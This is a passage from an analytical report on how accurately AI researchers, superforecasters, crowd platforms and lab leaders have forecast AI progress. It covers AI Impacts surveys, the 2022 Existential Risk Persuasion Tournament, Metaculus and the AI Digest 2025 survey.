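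An even larger gap separates two questions that appear to ask almost the same thing. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second should follow from the first, or come soon after it. The respondents instead put them many decades apart:

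| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

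*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But both survey questions came with the instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption", though some respondents may have overlooked it. The questions also differed in that only the one about machine intelligence included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about labor came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date.

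Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a third forecast, with a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for machine intelligence and far from the 93 for full automation. This is a reason to take the earlier date more seriously, but not a strong one, because people who have just thought about machines doing everything may overestimate past progress.

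The forecast also depends on how analysts process the answers. They must fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). AI Impacts combines them by taking the mean. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some achievement by 2045 at 90%, 60% and 6%. The mean is 52%, so the group's 50% date falls just before 2045. The median is 60%, which would put that date earlier.

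A single date from such a survey therefore deserves little trust. Changes between surveys are more informative because the questions have stayed almost the same. The 13-year shift for machine intelligence between 2022 and 2023 was statistically significant among respondents who received the fixed-probabilities version. The organisers invited authors from four more publication venues in 2023, but these authors' opinions were similar to those of the other respondents.

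### How the 2016 milestones turned out

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school essay. A milestone counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, achieve it in less than a year. In February 2023, Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the milestones and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. The experts had apparently judged the overall speed of progress well. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), compared with 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

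The experts were less good at telling which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 would happen, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.216, practically the same as the experts. Levermore assigned the experts' forecasts to the milestones at random and got a much worse score, 0.31, but he did this only once, and the average over all possible assignments is about 0.27. The experts evidently knew something about which tasks were easier, but only enough to offset the risk of giving different tasks different probabilities.

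Levermore's method may have been unfair to the experts. He rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%, so a milestone with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10% if the deadline fell in between. He assigned 10% to six of the ten milestones that AI achieved.

The score also depends on who decides what AI has achieved. After discussion with readers, Levermore reversed his verdicts on two milestones (playing the strategy game StarCraft and explaining moves in a computer game), which changed the score from 0.19 to 0.21. A program had beaten 99.8% of StarCraft players but not the champions, and people disagreed about whether that was enough. For a milestone on sorting long lists, they disagreed about whether any program counted or only the type of neural network described in the question.

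Alexander's list of achievements differs from Levermore's only in including the high-school essay. Levermore rejected it because he couldn't find an AI-written essay that had earned high marks. If he had accepted it, the experts' score would have been 0.24, barely better than answering 50% to everything. Alexander treats it as a triumph for the experts, because 2023 was exactly the year by which they had given it an even chance. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the experts' 50% dates and six came later or were overdue, which suggests no bias in either direction.

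The 2022 survey, which put the same questions to mostly new respondents, suggests that this success was partly luck. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened when the survey was taken. For example, a program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, yet the experts gave 2027 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to win the World Series of Poker.

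A question about something that has already happened can look like a trick, so respondents may have assumed the question meant something harder. Alexander answers this objection by pointing to five milestones that AI had not yet reached at the time of the survey. ChatGPT met all five about three months later, though the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years.

Alexander's explanation is that people answer according to how hard a task sounds. Whatever the current year, they say about three years if it sounds easy, five to ten if it sounds moderately hard and fifty if it sounds very hard. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved by six if only the survey date mattered, and not at all if the experts had kept to their original dates. That is about half the shift his explanation implies, although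 the experts could also have had good reasons to push some dates back, such as disappointment with robotics. One advance in language models accounts for most of the nine surprises, so they weren't independent mistakes.

### Who counts as an expert, and who answers

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reported in 2012 that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and from past predictions that had already failed. AI Impacts doubts this finding because of errors in the analysis. Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that the experts lacked relevant knowledge, since the non-experts may have been repeating what experts had told them.

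Experts also disagree, so the choice of experts affects the forecast. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. University researchers were more sceptical than those at leading AI companies about AI explosively speeding up its own development. The company researchers may know more about what the newest systems can do, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to choose to work at these companies. AI Impacts guesses that this kind of selection moves predictions by groups of optimists about two decades earlier.

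For some questions, AI researchers aren't the obvious experts. AI's effect on economic growth, for example, depends on how fast businesses change as well as on what the systems can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* therefore surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts as separate groups, along with 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

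Most people invited to AI Impacts' surveys don't answer, and the response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Inviting more people wouldn't correct the resulting error in an average, which is the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the difference between their average view and the respondents'. At a response rate of 10%, if non-respondents would have given dates ten years later than respondents on average, the survey's average is nine years too early.

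In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that the bias from who chooses to respond is probably small, because the invitation describes the topic only vaguely, respondents receive about $50, and 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Her team also compared the people who responded with those who didn't. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a fully representative survey might have produced an earlier date. This comparison covers only traits that the team could look up, and people with similar careers may still differ in both their views on AI and their willingness to respond.

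The latest AI Impacts survey probably also under-represents researchers at leading AI companies, who are the most likely to know unpublished results. AI Impacts draws its names from conferences where these companies publish less than they used to. According to Portfolio, the organisers think this is why the researchers are under-represented.

A forecast made without AI experts avoids some conflicts of interest. An employee who owns shares in an AI company benefits if investors expect rapid progress, and a professor whose research follows a rival approach benefits if they don't. These interests can bias even an honest forecast by influencing which arguments the forecaster examines closely. An anonymous survey reduces the temptation to exaggerate but doesn't prevent wishful thinking.

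### Predictions by the heads of laboratories

The heads of AI laboratories have some of the best information available, but they also have one of the strongest interests in what people believe, because predictions of rapid progress help to attract investors and staff. Unlike outside forecasters, they can make a prediction come true by spending money on it. Portfolio, citing the LEAP panel, says the median expert expects considerably less progress than these leaders do.

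FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks how the forecasts of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others have changed since 2023. These changes don't show whether the forecasts were accurate, so an assessment has to start from predictions with earlier deadlines. To avoid choosing only failures or only successes, one can require that the speaker ran a leading laboratory, named a result that others could check, and gave a deadline that has passed. Three well-known statements from 2024 and 2025 meet these criteria, though many others probably do too.

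In November 2024, Amodei said on Lex Fridman's podcast that in about ten months AI would solve at least 90% of a set of real programming problems. The best score had risen from about 3% to 50% that year. Scores then rose a lot further, as he expected, but by the end of September 2025 the best systems still solved fewer than 80% of the problems in a single attempt on SWE-bench Verified, the usual version of the test.

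In February 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that an internal model ranked about 50th in the world at competitive programming and that OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year. That September, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. His forecast was correct or close to it, though a student contest isn't the same as the world ranking he had mentioned.

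In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, that was not true of the software industry as a whole. In October, Amodei said it had become true within Anthropic, but he hadn't limited his forecast to his own company, so it is fairer to count it as a miss.

None of the three predictions came with a numerical probability, only words such as "probably" and "maybe", so they can't be given Brier scores. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the differences between them are what one would expect from inside knowledge. Altman was talking about his own company's unreleased model, whose results he had already seen. Amodei's prediction about code depended on how quickly thousands of other companies would change the way they work, and running a laboratory gave him much less information about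 that.

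## Experts and superforecasters on the same AI questions: the 2022 tournament

AI Impacts surveyed only AI researchers, so its results can't show whether superforecasters would have judged the milestones better. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time, so their forecasts can be compared directly.

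### How the tournament worked

In its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Philip Tetlock's research team said it would team up superforecasters with subject specialists. The questions concerned events less than three years, about ten years, or at least thirty years ahead. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, though published accounts disagree on whether there were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts or the reverse. The experts typically worked on the risks the tournament covered in university departments, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

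The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The later stages brought the two types together. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, far longer than people spend on a LEAP survey. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59 questions, while the Forecasting Research Institute counts 172, probably because many questions covered several dates and the institute counts each date separately.

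The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. They couldn't do this for forecasts about 2100, so they also used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. The AI questions with known outcomes are all short-range questions, on which participants could be scored against what happened.

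According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was designed in the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would together produce good forecasts that both groups could accept. This mostly didn't happen. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. The continued disagreement helps in comparing the groups, since they would have received the same scores if they had come to agree. The discussion also gave the superforecasters plenty of opportunity to hear the experts' arguments, so any mistakes they made about AI are hard to blame on a lack of contact with AI specialists.

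### The four AI outcomes

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. Three of them concerned the best score that an AI system would reach on a benchmark. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The fourth AI question was the one about Olympiad gold. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

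| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts came out ahead every time, with an average of 24.6% against 9.7%. They still thought each outcome less likely than not.

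These group figures are calculated from the participants' individual estimates. On questions with a numerical answer, each participant gave five estimates, ranging from a value they thought the answer had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. Suppose someone's 75% estimate for a benchmark is a score of 70 and her 95% estimate is 80. If the actual score is 75, halfway between the two, it falls at about her 85% point, so she gave roughly a 15% chance to a score that high or higher.

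The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't explain in its summary of the results how it combined the individual probabilities, and the method could matter a lot. If four experts had given the Olympiad result a 2% chance and a fifth had given it 35%, their mean would be 8.6%, the same as the published figure, but their median would be 2%, slightly below the superforecasters' 2.3%. One expert would then account for the group's entire lead. Nothing suggests that the real answers were so lopsided, but the group figures alone can't rule it out. Those figures are therefore much weaker evidence about any particular AI researcher than about the experts as a group.

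### How much four outcomes can show

The last column of the table gives likelihood ratios. When two people assign different probabilities to an event and it happens, the ratio of those probabilities measures how strongly the event favours one view over the other. Multiplying the prior odds on which of them has the better picture of the world by this ratio gives the updated odds.

If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios could simply be multiplied together:

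2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65 (using unrounded ratios).

That would be strong evidence. A reader impressed by the superforecasters' record in geopolitics might start out thinking them twice as likely as the experts to have the better picture of AI progress. After these results, she should put the odds at about 32 to 1 in favour of the experts, a probability of 97%.

But the outcomes weren't independent. If we assume the other extreme, that all four measure a single surprise about language models, the natural summary is the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8. The same reader would then only just change her mind, ending up at odds of 1.4 to 1 in favour of the experts, or 58%.

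The figure could arguably be slightly higher even if the outcomes were completely linked. If an AI good enough to win Olympiad gold were certain to do well on the other three tests, the probability of all four outcomes would equal the probability of the gold medal, and the ratio would be 3.7.

The four questions presumably count as more than one independent surprise but fewer than four. The formula given earlier for correlated questions gives a rough estimate. With a correlation of 0.8, the four questions are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and the evidence favours the experts by about 3.4 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 1.6, and the evidence favours the experts by about 5 to 1. The ratio would get near 65 to 1 only if the correlation were close to zero.

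Forecasts on different questions had common causes, one of which was how much participants expected companies to spend on training. As Alexander pointed out in 2023, the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million, although that estimate is very uncertain. Anyone who expected companies to spend half as much on training would also expect lower scores on every test that rewards larger models. Timing was another common cause. The participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so none of them had seen how much interest and investment it would attract.

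However, the Olympiad result depended partly on training models to work through problems at length before answering, as the systems that won gold in 2025 did. Developers made most of their progress on this after the rise in scores on the other tests was well under way, so someone could have foreseen one development and missed the other. This is a reason to prefer a ratio of perhaps 3 to 5 over the minimum, though the choice remains a judgement.

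The same uncertainty affects how harshly to judge the superforecasters. If a forecaster is well calibrated, half of all results will be above her median estimate, a tenth will be above her 90% point, and so on. The probabilities she gave to results at least as high as the actual ones will therefore average about 50% over many questions. The published percentages appear to be probabilities of this kind. If they are, and the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated group would have about a one in a thousand chance of averaging the superforecasters' 9.7% or less, and about a 4% chance of averaging the experts' 24.6% or less. But if all four results reflected the same surprise, those chances rise to about 10% and 25%, and a sensible forecaster could easily have had either result through bad luck.

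### Did the experts know more, or just expect more?

Progress was faster than expected on all four AI questions, so anyone who predicted fast progress would have done well, even a person who knew nothing about AI but believed that all technology advances quickly.

The tournament's climate questions are a reason to take this possibility seriously. On those questions too, the experts expected more from technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

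Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about the technologies they study, and AI happened to be the field where optimism in 2022 turned out to be right. But two climate questions are as small a sample as four AI questions, and AI experts may have had excellent reasons for optimism that hydrogen experts lacked. AI questions on which progress was slower than most people expected would help distinguish knowledge from general optimism, because experts with real knowledge should give lower probabilities on those questions than experts who are merely enthusiastic.

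The tournament's AI experts may also have been more bullish than AI researchers in general. Tetlock's team advertised the tournament on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many writers regard advanced AI as a serious danger, and asked applicants about their views on existential risk. People who fear powerful AI may expect it sooner. But Karger and colleagues have some evidence that this selection doesn't explain the experts' short-range forecasts about benchmarks. The participants most concerned about AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future.

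### Over all 38 questions, almost no difference

Experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups performed about equally well across all questions. The most accurate group of participants was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, this is the difference between an average forecaster and one who does better than 57% of the others. The comparison is fair to the experts because it includes their results on questions in their own fields.

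The overall tie is arguably more informative than the AI results, because 38 questions on several subjects are less likely than four on one subject to share a single cause. But an overall average can easily hide an advantage that exists only on AI, since the four AI outcomes make up about a tenth of the questions. If the experts were half a standard deviation better on those four and equal on everything else, and each question counted the same, their overall lead would be 0.5 × 4/38, or about 0.05 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from luck. Even a lead of a full standard deviation on AI would add only 0.11. The overall tie is therefore good evidence that experts are not generally much better than superforecasters at short-range questions in their fields, but weak evidence about AI in particular.

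The gap between both groups and the public was much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute also put questions to a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. That is ten times the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Choosing between an expert and a superforecaster therefore mattered much less for accuracy than choosing between either of them and an ordinary educated person. Part of the gap may come from effort, since the participants had months to read, discuss and revise. The gap also covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show how far behind the public was on AI.

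The tournament had no prediction market. Its public sample comes closest to showing the typical market participant's opinion, but a market price can be much more accurate than that opinion, as it was in the 2024 election.

### Two simple rules that individuals failed to beat

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two rules that require no judgement. One is to assume that nothing will change, and the other is to assume that the current trend will continue. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either rule.

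This is less damning than it sounds, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and a rule that always predicts "no change" gets a perfect score on those. Suppose there are ten independent questions about different disasters, each with a 2% chance of happening. The rule predicts 0% every time, while a perfectly informed forecaster predicts 2%. There is an 82% chance that none of the ten happens (0.98¹⁰). If none does, the rule gets a Brier score of zero and the forecaster gets 0.0004, so the rule wins narrowly by ignoring a real risk. Over a very large number of such questions, the forecaster would score better, averaging 0.0196 against the rule's 0.02, but a single tournament has far too few questions for that.

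Other questions concerned quantities that change slowly. If a country's share of electricity from wind and solar has been rising by about a percentage point a year, extending that trend for two years will usually give a decent forecast. A forecaster who reads the news and adjusts that estimate by a point will sometimes improve it, but can just as easily make it worse.

The AI questions were different, and predicting "no change" must have done badly on the benchmarks. If a forecaster expected some improvement on the 2022 score, and the actual score was higher than she predicted, her forecast was closer to the truth than the old score was. Predicting "no change" also fails on the Olympiad question, because no AI had won a gold medal before.

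The Forecasting Research Institute's summary compares the participants with the two rules over the whole set of questions and gives no separate result for AI. A rule can do much worse than a forecaster on AI and still score better overall. Suppose that "no change" does better than a forecaster by 0.04 Brier points on each of 34 questions about other subjects, and worse by 0.30 on each of four AI questions. It gains 1.36 points and loses 1.20, so it finishes ahead, and the total would mislead a reader interested only in AI.

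Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. Taking the median gave a gain of about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the ranking to about the 84th percentile. This gain was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The median probably also beat the "no change" rule, though the evidence is weak. It did not beat trend extrapolation.

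Taking the median doesn't correct a mistake that almost everyone makes, however, and most of the errors on the AI questions were in the same direction. The average of the two groups' forecasts for Olympiad gold is about 5%, which is better than the superforecasters' forecast and worse than the experts', but still far too low. Someone who combined the two groups' forecasts in 2022 would have been almost as surprised in July 2025 as someone who relied on only one group.

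It is hard to say whether extending a trend would have worked better on these four questions, because there were so few past results. QuALITY came out in December 2021, only about six months before the tournament began. MATH dated from the spring of 2021 and MMLU from the autumn of 2020. A straight line through so few scores would depend heavily on which models had been tested. For the Olympiad there was no series of past results at all, so a forecaster would first have had to choose another measure of mathematical ability and decide what level of it a gold medal required. Knowing the field ought to help with both decisions, but two specialists could easily disagree about them.

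The questions due in 2030 should provide evidence that depends less on test scores. They include American spending on computer research and development, the share of the US economy from software and information services, and the proportion of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. These outcomes depend on how businesses and workers respond to AI as well as on what the systems can do, so a forecaster who was right about the benchmarks could still be wrong about them. If the experts are also more accurate on these questions, their advantage will be much harder to attribute to one lucky guess about language models.

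## Later contests and panels: crowds, experts and the public from 2021 to 2026

The experts' lead on AI in the XPT would be more convincing if other contests had produced the same result. Several have put AI questions to researchers, volunteers on forecasting sites or members of the public. Their participants and questions differ, so their results can't simply be combined, but they cover many more outcomes than the XPT's four, and some are much more recent.

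### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people to forecast. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, which the XPT also used.

Hypermind's forecasters had predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH by the first deadline, June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, far above what they had thought likely. They underestimated the MMLU score too. Most of the error on MATH came from one new model, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7%. One participant later recalled that the first version of the contest also limited how wide a range a forecaster could enter, which would have made any surprise look less likely than she really thought it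 was. Steinhardt's impression at the time, based on hallway conversations, was that machine-learning researchers, himself included, had expected even less progress than Hypermind's forecasters.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts on 17 July 2022 and compared them a year later with those of Metaculus and Hypermind. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were similar, and he judged them a little better than his own. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score again fell far outside their range, even though they had an extra month and could read his forecasts before submitting theirs.

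The Hypermind forecasters' mistake on MMLU shows how technical knowledge can help. When Steinhardt published his forecasts, Hypermind's median for June 2023 was 72.5%, but he had calculated that just combining the methods behind two existing models would reach 74.2%. The Hypermind forecast therefore allowed for less progress in a year than researchers could have made with existing methods. A generalist could have done the same calculation, but only if she knew that the two methods existed and would work together.

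Steinhardt had also written down why he expected progress, so he could check his reasons as well as his numbers. For MATH, his reasons included larger models, more training on mathematics and better use of step-by-step reasoning. He estimated that about 8 points of the year's improvement came from training a model on its own worked solutions, 5 from a larger model and 4 from a better balance between a model's size and its training data. He had expected gains of about that size from most of these sources, but he had forgotten that new models would also train on more data overall.

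Two successful forecasts are weak evidence of skill, and both of these depended on GPT-4, which set the MMLU record and, in a version with extra training, the MATH record. The MATH result also depended on the contest's rules. A better way of choosing among a model's answers would have added about 10 points, but the contest didn't count it because the developers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. Steinhardt concluded that experts forecast much better when they give formal probabilities, with a small reward for accuracy, than when they talk informally. Before the 2024 scores were known, he also judged that the XPT's AI experts had done better than its superforecasters.

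### Metaculus's scores on AI questions

The crowd did worse on a larger set of Metaculus questions. In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the site, with prize money for accurate forecasters. Between 25 and 100 people answered each one. Open Philanthropy (2023) published a review of the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus (higher is better).

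Unlike the log score for yes-or-no questions, this one compares a forecast with the even spread of probability that someone who knew nothing would give. Suppose a question asks for a benchmark score between 0 and 100. An even spread gives each one-point interval 1%. If a forecaster gives 2% to the interval that contains the outcome, her log score is the natural logarithm of 2/1, or about 0.69. If she gives it 1%, her score is zero, and if she gives it less, her score is negative. If the site uses natural logarithms, the average of 0.701 means that the crowd typically gave the outcome about twice the probability that an even spread would have. Across all of the site's numerical questions, the multiple is nearly nine. If the site uses base 2, the multiples are 1.6 and 4.5. The crowd did better than an even spread on about 70% of the AI questions.

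The comparison may exaggerate how badly the crowd did on AI, because the score depends on the range of answers that the question's author chose. If the author of the benchmark question had allowed answers from 0 to 200, an even spread would have given each interval 0.5%, and the same 2% forecast would have scored 1.39, double its actual score, without telling anyone more about AI. Questions about AI may have had narrower ranges than questions about other subjects, or they may be harder. The review also suggests that they may have attracted less careful forecasting, despite the prizes.

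Its findings on bias don't depend so heavily on the range. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the crowd looked unbiased overall, with outcomes above and below its median forecast about equally often. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the share prices of technology companies, though this could have been chance. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic, with more outcomes below the 10th percentile of its forecasts than between the 10th and the 50th.

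Some of these indicators have little to do with AI. The computing questions included the total processing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in six months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the review provides little evidence of how the crowd has performed since.

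The choice of forecasters may have mattered more than their number. The review found no relation between the number of forecasters on a question and the crowd's accuracy. An earlier, smaller tournament among leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists had an average log score of 1.766 on numerical questions. This suggests that selecting participants helped, but the score covers only 11 questions, which differed from those in the later tournament and may have been easier.

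EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes research published in October 2026 on about a million questions and contracts from four platforms. Across all subjects together, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. Crowd forecasts that are well calibrated on other subjects may therefore not be well calibrated on AI, as noted earlier for market prices.

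### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast where several indicators would stand a year later. It recruited mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts.

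The respondents don't clearly belong to any of the usual groups. Although 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of it leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. They were mostly junior specialists who expected faster progress than nearly anyone else, so their forecasts might have seemed likely to be too high.

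Respondents were mostly not well calibrated. The last column of the table below gives the share of their 80% ranges that contained the outcome, which would be about 80% with good calibration.

| Indicator | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
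| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

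On the five benchmarks, respondents' ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, which is very good for people who mostly had no forecasting record. But only about two fifths of respondents to the benchmark questions gave ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, largely through luck. While people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. These errors offset each other when the forecasts were combined, and a different mix of early and late respondents would have produced a worse forecast.

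Metaculus posed the same question in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). At one point the median forecast was 65.7%, with half of the crowd's probability between 52% and 78.5%. That was much too high, though it came from only 15 forecasters. The latest estimate Metaculus shows is 42.4%, from 22 forecasters. The crowd could keep revising until the last day of 2025, so its final estimate would have scored far better than its early one but been far less useful for planning the year ahead.

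People who knew FrontierMath well also overestimated how AI systems would score on it. In May 2025 an analyst at Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, predicted that the best score would clearly exceed 50%, and thought 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that could solve most of the graduate-level problems should have scored close to 75%. In hindsight he thinks that these levels don't match well with what is difficult for AI systems, and that he gave too much weight to the jump from o3.

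Respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points for a different kind of reason. Some argued that companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would suggest that their model was dangerous. Others ignored the past trend and said only that the tasks were hard. The first argument is about how companies behave, so technical knowledge of AI wouldn't have shown whether it was right.

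Benchmarks can also change after people have made their forecasts. A revision in July 2025 altered most of OSWorld's tasks. Epoch AI has since corrected FrontierMath, which now has 295 problems in its base set and 43 in a harder extension, for a total of 338. A forecast of a FrontierMath score for a later year could therefore be judged on a different set of problems from the one the forecaster had in mind. The RE-Bench outcome is incomplete, since it comes from five of the seven tasks and the newest models from two companies had not been tested on it, so the true best score may have been higher.

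The forecasters' largest error was to predict a combined revenue rate for three AI companies that was about half the actual one. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct total, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. The Metaculus crowd had slightly overestimated economic indicators a few years earlier, so one cannot correct AI forecasts by assuming that people always overestimate or always underestimate AI's economic effects.

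Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their average accuracy scores were −0.014 and +0.059, on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). One would expect this if people disagree about the date mainly because they disagree about what benchmarks mean. A person can correctly predict a steep rise in benchmark scores and still think AI is decades from replacing workers, because they believe the tests leave out most of what makes those workers' jobs difficult.

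The result does not cover committed sceptics. Nine tenths of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so most of those with "longer" timelines still expected it within about fifteen years. The survey also had no comparison group of superforecasters or members of the public, so it shows that one community predicted benchmarks well in one year, but not whether its knowledge of AI was the reason. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026.

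### Help with biological weapons

The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for acting autonomously would also rise from low to medium, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. This score means little by itself because it covers only three related outcomes, and the weapons forecast contributed most of the error.

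To raise the weapons rating, a model had to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or meaningfully help someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that no model would invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI agrees in its analysis. But they didn't expect models to help people with basic training, which was enough for the higher rating.

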